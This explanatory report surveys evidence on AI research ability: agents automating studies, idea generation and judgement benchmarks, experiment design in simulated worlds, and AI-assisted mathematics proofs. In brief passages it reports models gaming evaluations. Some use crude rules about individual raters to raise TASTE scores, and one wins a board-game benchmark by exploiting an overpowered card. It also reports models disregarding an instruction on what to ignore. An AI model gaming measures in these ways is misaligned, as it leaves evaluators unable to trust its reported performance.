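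The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial check, because it used Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent improved on the first by finding and using data that had changed in the real world, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, tested its ideas on too little data and contributed nothing new. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, OpenClaw with an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app, so OpenClaw can support a long project. Whatever the software, the papers may have been worse because the agents had to submit one and couldn't report that they had found no answer.

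Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the leading models, and the closest evidence on newer models covers a wider range of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch's staff regularly do, including planning research projects and graphic design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. In November, Hong reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. These tasks allow comparison with a human standard, but an average that includes planning and graphic design is only loosely related to research ability.

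Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test closer to AI research. Agents had 12 hours for each of 25 problems and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target, but we can't tell much from this about how close they are to human level unless people attempt the same problems.

### What agents' strengths are worth

The difference between scored and open-ended work matters greatly for forecasting how much AI will speed up research. If engineering takes half of a project's time and agents make it 100 times faster, but the other half takes as long as before, the whole project is only about twice as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan use this rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, to argue that agents' success on narrow tasks won't produce explosive progress while other parts of research remain slow.

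The argument depends on how much of AI research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If companies can make most of their progress by improving measurable things such as training speed, the speedrun is the more relevant test, and the best agent in it closed four-fifths of the gap to the human record. If progress depends more on new methods and well-chosen questions, Epoch's test and the shadow evaluations, in which agents achieved little, are more relevant.

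## How well AI chooses questions and ideas

In most tests of research agents, people chose the question. The NanoGPT speedrun had a fixed goal, and even in the shadow evaluations each agent received the central question of someone else's paper. A researcher working independently also has to come up with questions, avoid repeating variations on one theme, and decide which question deserves months of work. AI models now produce plausible ideas easily, but they tend to repeat themselves. When choosing between research proposals, most models have agreed with experts about as often as expected by chance.

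### How to score an idea

Researchers often use blind rating, in which experts score each idea without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. These scores measure how promising each idea looks on paper but not how varied a model's ideas are, since a model could earn ten high scores with ten versions of one idea. To measure variety, researchers have the model generate a large batch of ideas, remove the near-duplicates and count the rest.

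To test whether a model can judge ideas, researchers can show it two proposals and check whether it picks the one that experts prefer. Guessing would succeed half the time. They can also ask it to predict a later outcome, such as which of two papers was cited more or which of two methods worked better. This kind of test depends less on the opinions of a few experts, although citations reflect fashion as well as quality.

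### Ideas before and after the experiments

For the best-known blind comparison, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write new research ideas and review a mix of human and AI ideas. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, by a margin that chance would rarely produce, and as slightly less feasible.

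Software helped the language model by looking up related papers, generating 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removing duplicates and running a tournament to rank the rest.

Even experts find it hard to judge novelty from a description, so the same group had people carry out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned human and AI ideas to 43 expert researchers. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports the average change in score between the written idea and the finished project.

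| Measure | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers gave the AI ideas 6.00 for effectiveness and the human ideas 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas' score fell to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, at 4.78. The final difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the study is better evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were superior.

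The tournament could explain part of the drop. Choosing the best-looking ideas from thousands will select many that look better than they are, and the human ideas had not gone through such a tournament. If so, a more inventive model would not solve the problem without a better way to judge ideas.

Newer models can write proposals that experts find respectable. For the benchmark *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. A rating of 3 meant an idea typical of a research fellow, and a 5 meant one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Just over half of the 1,071 ratings were 3 or higher, but only 2% were 5. The benchmark's creators had selected the proposals heavily, keeping three of the 80 that Opus 4.6 wrote for each question. The raters also knew that a model had written the proposals.

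In an earlier test, in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship, against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The selectors didn't know that a model had written any of them. One AI-written proposal came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Baig and colleagues had picked these two from 40 AI-written ones, so human judgement contributed to even the middling result.

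### Variety

A model that can write one respectable proposal may not be able to write a thousand different ones. Of the 4,000 rough ideas that the 2024 system generated on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. More recent models still tend to converge on similar ideas. In Anthropic's experiments this August, for example, agents trying to reduce sycophancy nearly all relied on the same published approach. Baig and colleagues had to create variety by giving Opus 4.6 summaries of different papers each time it wrote a batch. People still gave feedback on diversity during the final selection.

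A count of distinct ideas doesn't show whether they cover the subjects that matter. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the overall spread of AI ideas with that of ideas in human-written papers. For a similar comparison in *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models came close to people in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches.

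This test scores a model on how well it anticipates what researchers were about to do. An excellent proposal that nobody else had thought of would count as a miss, so the test can't detect the kind of originality that Wolf finds lacking in AI. But most good research isn't revolutionary, and a model that can't anticipate the methods specialists are about to try probably understands the field less well than they do.

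### Choosing between proposals

TASTE tests judgement more directly by asking a model to predict which of two AI-written safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. It contains 92 such pairs. Four researchers rated each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes a pair only if, after discussion, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, which Baig and colleagues use as their estimate of human performance.

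Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, at 60%. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

With 92 pairs, luck has a large effect on these scores. The standard error, which measures typical chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 92), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to about 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share proposals. Four proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, so a model that misjudges one of them can lose several points.

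Fable 5's lead looks even less secure beside the other scores. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is almost exactly what 19 models would produce by guessing. If 19 models guessed independently, the top score would typically be about 60%. When Baig and colleagues asked models for their own opinion instead of asking them to predict a particular researcher's opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 62%.

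Some signs suggest that Fable 5 is doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs without any of the four overused proposals. Human agreement on those pairs was about 70%, but with so few pairs, the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The 17-point gap on the full benchmark is harder to attribute to chance, although the human figure could be from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs Baig and colleagues had left out.

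Nine of the 19 models in the study came out after Fable 5, and none beat its score. The three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released in July, scored 48% each. A model may score below 50% by chance rather than because it prefers bad research, since someone guessing would score under 45% about one time in six.

The models' errors follow some patterns. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only 31% of these when it could see the question, and on 47% when it couldn't. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average. Researchers and models were both told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question, but the models often based their choice on it anyway. This is the sort of mistake we would expect if, as Wolf worries, developers are training obedient assistants, though 18 pairs is a small sample.

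Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences, at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models apparently recognised novelty but gave it little weight in their own choices. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites a similar finding that AI-written reviews of papers concentrate on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than expert reviews do. Part of the gap between models and researchers may therefore come from different priorities, which developers could probably change more easily than they could fix a lack of knowledge.

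### Whether experts are the right standard

Before discussion, researchers in the TASTE study agreed only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Discussion raised agreement only when a researcher was strongly confident, and agreement rose further when the scores differed more. The benchmark's filters make its labels more reliable, but they also limit it to choices that at least one expert found clear, which leaves out many real decisions about what to study.

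The labels also come from very few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, so the benchmark depends heavily on that person's taste. The researchers had 90 minutes to rate 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong doubted that the researchers could form a considered opinion in that time, or that models could form one without searching the web.

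More time wouldn't have removed every disagreement. Fable 5 classified 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. In 21%, they disagreed about how much weight to give importance, novelty and the chance of success, a question that experiments can't settle.

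Si and colleagues' follow-up gives another reason for caution, because experts who read the AI ideas gave them high scores that the experiments didn't support. A model that always agreed with experts would make the same mistake. So low scores on TASTE are fairly good evidence that a model can't yet stand in for an experienced adviser, but weaker evidence that the projects it picks would fail.

### Learning from results

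Researchers can avoid relying on expert opinion by checking a model's choices against what happened later. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) asked models to compare papers by how quickly they would collect citations. Leading models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure, because a paper can collect them quickly by introducing a convenient dataset or belonging to a crowded field. The same doubt applies to the more optimistic claim in the title of *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026), which Baig and colleagues list among the work that relies on citations.

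Experimental results are a better standard, and training has helped models predict them. Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from conference papers and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict which idea in each pair had done better on benchmarks (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025). On pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for human experts. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than guessing. Current models may therefore lack this kind of judgement mainly because developers haven't trained them for it.

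The system did almost as well, at 63.6%, on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI agent had generated. But predicting which of two methods will score higher is different from deciding whether the problem they address is worth solving. A model could become excellent at such predictions by learning which techniques usually work, without learning to judge which problems matter.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* describes a proposal by Si and colleagues to train models to predict how ideas will turn out, and to use the results of real experiments to improve the next batch of ideas. Models would then get some of the feedback on their research judgement that they already get in mathematics and programming. However, each result in the 2025 follow-up took an expert more than 100 hours, so the process would be slow unless agents could run the experiments reliably themselves.

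Expert preferences are cheaper to collect, but models may learn the wrong things from them. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, some models improved and others got worse. Many used crude rules about individual researchers, for example that one usually gave 3s and marked down projects that relied on synthetic data. These rules could raise a model's score on TASTE without improving its judgement of research.

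OpenAI has started to test predictions in biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes Bio-Probe, in which a model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had obtained but not yet published, so a model can't have memorised them. Using experimental results also avoids disputes between raters. But 21 results are very few. If the predictions were yes-or-no, the standard error for someone guessing would be about 11 percentage points.

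### Whether ideas are the bottleneck

AI may produce ideas so quickly that testing them becomes the slower step. A biologist with time for three experiments a year can still run only three if a model suggests a thousand.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validation the new bottleneck in science, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes experimental validation as still expensive and time-consuming. But slow testing and a long backlog don't show that the untested hypotheses are good. A scientist with fifty mediocre ideas and no time to test them could still benefit from one excellent idea.

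A backlog of untested ideas also makes good judgement more valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidate ideas, of which ten would work, and can test only ten. If it chooses at random, it will find one success on average. Adding another 100 ideas of the same quality wouldn't change that average, but a judge who could reliably pick out the ideas that work would find ten successes in the original list. Computing power is often the scarce resource in AI research, and *TastyBench* similarly argues that better choices would produce more insight from the same amount of it.

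Poor judgement about which ideas to test does more harm when each test takes longer. In Anthropic's experiments with automatic scores, each attempt took about half an hour of training, so the agents had time for many bad guesses. A drug trial can take years, so a laboratory that runs the wrong one can't quickly try another idea. The same weakness in choosing ideas would therefore slow AI far more in medicine than in the parts of AI research where a computer returns a score within the hour.

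## How well AI designs experiments

Researchers can calculate how much an experiment is likely to reveal about whether an idea is right, so they can grade a model's choice of experiments without relying on expert judgment. Several groups have done this in simulated worlds where they know the right answer. Most models chose poor experiments, misread the results, or both, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved every task in one of these tests.

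### Expected information gain

Suppose fish are dying in a lake. A biologist thinks there is a 1/2 chance that low oxygen is killing them, a 1/4 chance that it is a parasite and a 1/4 chance that it is a pesticide. Information theory measures this uncertainty by its entropy, H:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The biologist's uncertainty is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

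Suppose a test reliably shows whether low oxygen is the cause. The test has a 1/2 chance of being positive, which would leave no uncertainty. If it is negative, the parasite and the pesticide are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after the test is 0.5 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

A test for the parasite has a 1/4 chance of being positive. If it is negative, low oxygen has a probability of 2/3 and the pesticide 1/3, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty after the test is 3/4 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is 0.81 bits. If the tests cost the same, the biologist should test oxygen first.

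The formula leaves out cost. If the oxygen test costs $400 and the parasite test $100, the parasite test gives more information per dollar.

It also assumes that the biologist knows how likely each result is under each hypothesis. Hot weather lowers the oxygen in a lake and may also help the parasite spread, so oxygen could be low even if the parasite is killing the fish. The weather is a confounder, something that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome. A biologist who forgets about it will overestimate how much they can learn from an oxygen reading. A better experiment would be to keep fish in two tanks of lake water at the same temperature and pump air into only one, with the other as the control. If the fish survive only in the tank with extra air, low oxygen is probably to blame.

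No calculation helps with a hypothesis that nobody has listed. If toxic algae are killing the fish but the biologist hasn't thought of them, the formula assigns no value to a test for algae.

### Discovering the laws of simulated worlds

In *BoxingGym*, Gandhi, Li and colleagues (2025) used this formula to score language models. They built ten simulated settings, including the spread of a disease and the growth of dugongs, and let each model run up to ten experiments. They compared the expected gain from the model's choices with that from the best of 100 random experiments. On that measure, a model that chose the parasite test when the oxygen test was available would fall 0.19 bits short. They also checked whether a model's written explanation helped a second model, which had seen no data, make predictions.

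GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments of the six models at launch. Models often predicted better when the instructions didn't tell them what they were studying. Some made a strong assumption, for example that a signal faded symmetrically around a central point, and didn't revise it after more experiments. One version of Qwen made good predictions in some settings despite choosing relatively uninformative experiments, so a model can be better at learning from experiments than at choosing them.

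All six models are now old. BoxingGym doesn't account for cost and supplies the type of experiment in advance, and in two of its settings a language model simulates the human participants. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the benchmark to test a system that combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design. It leaves out those two settings because they measure the simulator's preferences rather than a scientific mechanism.

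*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) requires models to discover altered laws of physics. It changes 12 real laws in 108 ways, for example by making gravity weaken with a different power of distance, so that a model can't recall the answer. The model chooses values such as two masses and the distance between them, and a simulator returns the force. In harder tasks, the simulator returns only the behaviour of a larger system, such as an orbit, and the model has to infer the law from that. An answer counts as correct if the formula has the right structure, even if the constants are wrong.

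The table compares some launch scores with those that *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported in November. The paper's software, EpiCompass, records each hypothesis, the evidence for and against it, and the model's confidence in it.

| Model | Tested | All tasks (%) | Hardest tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75.9 | 40.3 |
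| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 65.4 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 50.6 | 5.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 2026 | 66.5 | 12.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B with EpiCompass | 2026 | 72.1 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2026 | 37.7 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with EpiCompass | 2026 | 53.0 | 17.6 |

None of the 2026 scores comes from a leading model, so they don't show how close the benchmark is to being solved. Comparing the two years is also risky. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored well below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably at least in part because the test conditions differed.

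Comparisons within Yu and colleagues' study are safer, and they show a reversal we would not expect if performance depended on a single general ability. The study includes NewtonBench and a benchmark on the speed of enzyme reactions, both of which require a model to choose experiments and find a formula. Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse on NewtonBench than the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 46.6%. On the enzyme benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.7% and Flash-Lite scored 64.2%.

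NewtonBench gives models the relevant variables, but scientists often have to discover them. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles and forces that change over time. A model places particles, watches how they move and submits both a program that predicts their motion and an explanation. To pass, it needs a prediction error below 10% and an explanation that scores at least 0.9 out of 1. In May, the best of 11 models passed about half the worlds, but it consistently failed where it had to uncover hidden structure, as it would in the lake example if the cause weren't on the list.

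### Finding causes on a budget

A controlled experiment is especially important when one thing affects another indirectly. Fertiliser that washes into a lake can feed algae, which use up the oxygen and kill the fish. Removing the fertiliser would save the fish, but it wouldn't show that fertiliser harms them directly. To test that, an experimenter has to vary the fertiliser while keeping the algae and the oxygen constant.

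In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents many problems in which they had to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and by how much. An agent can observe cases or run experiments, which use more of its budget, until the budget runs out. The variables have random names, so knowledge of biology or economics doesn't help. The study covers 6,727 attempts by 13 models.

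When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received data from properly controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. With data from experiments that let other variables change, it did so in nine. Agents did far worse when they had to design their own experiments. Liu and colleagues attributed 94.4% of errors to experimental design when effects were linear, and 84.5% when they were nonlinear, because the evidence the agent had gathered included no comparison that could isolate the effect.

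These percentages probably overstate how much better experiments would help. In 80% of the linear attempts with stored observations and 68% of the nonlinear ones, the agent already had enough data to identify the direct causes but never did the necessary calculation. Access to four basic statistical tools also raised success more than multiplying the budget by 125 did. So some of what Liu and colleagues call a design failure is a failure to analyse data the agent already had.

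In the linear problems, the larger budget raised the success rate from 17% to 78%, mainly because the agents tested more variables. Only 15% of attempts at that budget included even one controlled experiment. Limiting how much the agents could buy at once raised success from 21% to 64%, and the share of attempts with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73%. The limit helped because the agents had been choosing badly how many cases to include in each experiment, and it effectively set that number.

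In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found the right causes every time. Two other models also used controls unprompted but succeeded only 60% and 53% of the time. Three models never ran a controlled experiment until they were given a written five-step procedure, and then they succeeded 87%, 73% and 40% of the time. Two of these three did better than the two weaker models that used controls unprompted, so knowing to use controls isn't enough to do well. These percentages appear to come from about 15 problems each, and a model with a true success rate of 80% would solve all 15 about one time in 28.

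A model's success had little to do with its price or size. One cheap "flash" model solved 93% of the problems, more than any larger "pro" model in the comparison. On a harder set it solved 91%, while a pro model from the same family solved 36%. This is a further reason not to use a model's general standing to predict how well it will do research.

AI models also showed weaknesses on two related benchmarks. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026), a classical statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 42.7%, compared with 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22.9% for GPT-5.4. Random answers scored 23.6%, so close to the models' scores that Deb and colleagues treat the results mainly as a check on their benchmark. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stopping too early was a major weakness, and that making agents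 check their conclusions for consistency helped.

### Choosing experiments or reading the results

An agent can fail because it chose the wrong experiment, carried it out badly or misread the result. Simulations reveal little about how well an agent carries out experiments, since it only has to submit some numbers and the computer runs the experiment. Yu and colleagues saw crashed programs and miscopied formulas, but concluded that these were not the main difficulties.

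Wiemann and colleagues tested the models' choice of experiments separately by having the computer place particles at random. The open-source models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, so choosing their own helped little. The models may also have been too weak at analysis to benefit from better data.

Measurements don't always need to be chosen cleverly. In *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026), a conventional program chose most of the measurements in NewtonBench while a language model proposed the laws. With GPT-4.1 and access to a code interpreter, the average number of measurements fell from 43.0 to 8.9, and predictions became more accurate. But GPT-4.1 recovered 11 of 24 laws when the program chose measurements at random, and ten with each of the two versions that looked for measurements on which rival laws disagreed. The improvement probably came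 largely from the rest of the procedure, which included automatic data analysis and limits on how many measurements to take at once. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these tasks had no noise, so almost any measurement was useful.

Noise makes experimental results harder for models to interpret. When Zheng and colleagues added random errors at a level of just 0.0001, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on NewtonBench fell by 12–16%. Access to a code interpreter also lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that stronger models used the interpreter to fit the details of an early hypothesis instead of looking for a better one.

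Yu and colleagues classified the errors in 243 attempts at NewtonBench by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model made claims that its own data didn't support in 25.1% of attempts, considered too narrow a range of hypotheses in 16.9%, and kept a belief after recognising evidence against it in 15.7%. EpiCompass, which improves record-keeping, reduced these figures to 19.8%, 14.8% and 9.5%, so it helped more with revising beliefs than with finding new ideas. On the enzyme benchmark, however, a narrow search was the most common reason for failure.

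Prior knowledge can also stop a model from using evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which Claude agents analysed biological data and gave the right answer 95% of the time on average. When the measure also required their answers to change with the data, the average fell to 41%. Hiding the gene names made the agents respond more to reversed evidence, so they were apparently able to analyse the data but trusted what they already knew. Scientists also trust prior knowledge over surprising data, often for good reason, because the data may well contain a mistake. But an agent that always does so can't discover that accepted knowledge is wrong.

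The evidence therefore points to different weaknesses in different tasks. The lack of controlled comparisons is a serious weakness when an agent has to separate direct from indirect causes. But when it has to find a law from measurements that are easy to obtain, misreading the data and holding on to early ideas seem to matter at least as much.

### Learning from earlier attempts

The best next experiment depends on what the last one showed. If the first test rules out low oxygen, the parasite and the pesticide each have a probability of 1/2. A test for the parasite is now expected to give 1 bit of information, up from 0.81, while repeating the oxygen test would give none. A researcher who doesn't learn from each result will therefore choose later experiments badly, even if the first was well chosen.

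EBR-bench measures this kind of learning with the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which players can complete up to 21 objectives. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, models played 10 or 30 times and could take notes. They were told that only the last fifth of their games would count, so they could experiment in the rest, but their scores stayed roughly flat.

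The models were poor at deciding what to try. Players build a deck of 24 cards before each game, and the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. A coarse count gives 32 types of deck, yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. The models also played the games themselves badly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round to "fatigue", the game's version of damage, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A detailed strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so a lack of good notes wasn't the whole problem.

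Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Epoch recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game, two of whom dropped out. They had the same information as the models and could each play up to ten games. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, was the first to beat the median person on average. According to Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* (2026), it got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch has now banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the game was supposed to test.

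Finding that card was a discovery, but a high score doesn't show that a model learned through practice. Epoch therefore compares a model's score after ten games with its score when it has only two and must do well at once. As of October, the extra practice gained Claude Opus 5.5 five objectives in one version of the test, and gained other leading models two or three. For people, Epoch compares the first two games with the last two. This comparison may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early games didn't count. An outside audit found that agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Good notes are just as necessary in a laboratory, where the reason an experiment failed may matter months later.

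### Successes and the real laboratory

GPT-6 Astra has also done well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that measures how many actions a model needs to solve an unfamiliar environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The benchmark is closer to designing experiments than a test of knowledge is, because a wasted action is much like an uninformative measurement. However, the comparison covers only the levels that Astra completed, and a model may be most efficient on the levels that are easiest for it.

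AI has also produced results in real laboratories. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* paper by Boiko and others as an example of language-model agents planning and running chemistry experiments. The Virtual Lab used AI agents to design nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against the virus that causes COVID-19, and then tested them experimentally. But designing a protein that works is different from designing an informative experiment, because people can test a hundred candidate proteins in a standard way and keep the best. These results show that AI can contribute to laboratory work, but comparing it with a scientist would require giving both the same question, equipment and budget.

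Real laboratories also have difficulties that the simulations leave out. Samples can be contaminated and instruments can drift, so a scientist has to ask whether a strange result is a discovery or a fault. Many real problems also have causes that nobody has measured. Liu and colleagues left such causes out of their benchmark, so even Astra's perfect score doesn't show that it would have proposed the algae as a cause.

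## Whether the research gaps close as models improve

People who expect AI's general ability to keep rising can accept that today's models are poor at judging research questions. They argue that models were also poor at advanced mathematics until recently, and that the gaps in research will close in the same way.

### Open problems in mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the leading models.

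These problems already had known answers, which was Wolf's complaint about such benchmarks, but AI also solved open problems in the same period. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

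By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a function built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant, calculated from the function's slopes, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. That makes it better evidence of originality than a benchmark score.

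The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came even more abruptly. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. In August, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude.

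He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean community declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, according to the statement reproduced in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before most of them could say why, the situation the Fields medallists had warned about.

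### Who supplied the ideas

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had them combine two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and he found the right setting for trying the same combination on the real problem. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. His main example is a step that needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, a choice Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. He says there were tens of similar moments.

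If this account is right, Claude supplied ideas that an expert in the field had not had, so it did more than carry out a human plan. That counts against the view that language models can only rearrange known methods. But Riemann posed the question in 1859, and Alpöge chose the direction. The account also comes from only one participant, and nobody has tested how far Alpöge or Claude would have got alone.

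Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is a good reply to the objection that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it, so that its successes reveal little about the rest. AI's supporters can't have selected the target afterwards if it was fixed beforehand. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which doesn't obviously include choosing a research question.

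Another success is harder to interpret. OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians beforehand, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. People had also done a good deal to work out where to look for a breakdown. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 2013 Hou and Luo simulated on a computer a fluid in a cylinder that might make the related Euler equations break down.

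All these results show originality in finding answers, but critics such as Wolf were asking whether models can find original questions. A forecaster can reasonably reply that the distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because solving a hard problem involves posing many smaller questions, such as which toy problem to study or which lemma (an intermediate result) would help. Claude probably made many such choices in those 17 million lines. But it could find out fairly soon whether a lemma helped, since it knew what it was trying to prove.

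### What many cheap attempts can replace

AI may not need good judgement if it can afford to be wrong often. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An expert whose ideas work 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model whose ideas work 1% of the time needs about 220 attempts to reach the same chance. If a computer can check each attempt in minutes, the model may well succeed first.

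Several systems for mathematics work this way. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent that solved nine open Erdős problems. Language models propose proof strategies, and Lean checks each step. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly alters programs and keeps the better ones. Across 67 problems, it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. Covering dozens of problems in that time would take dozens of such experts.

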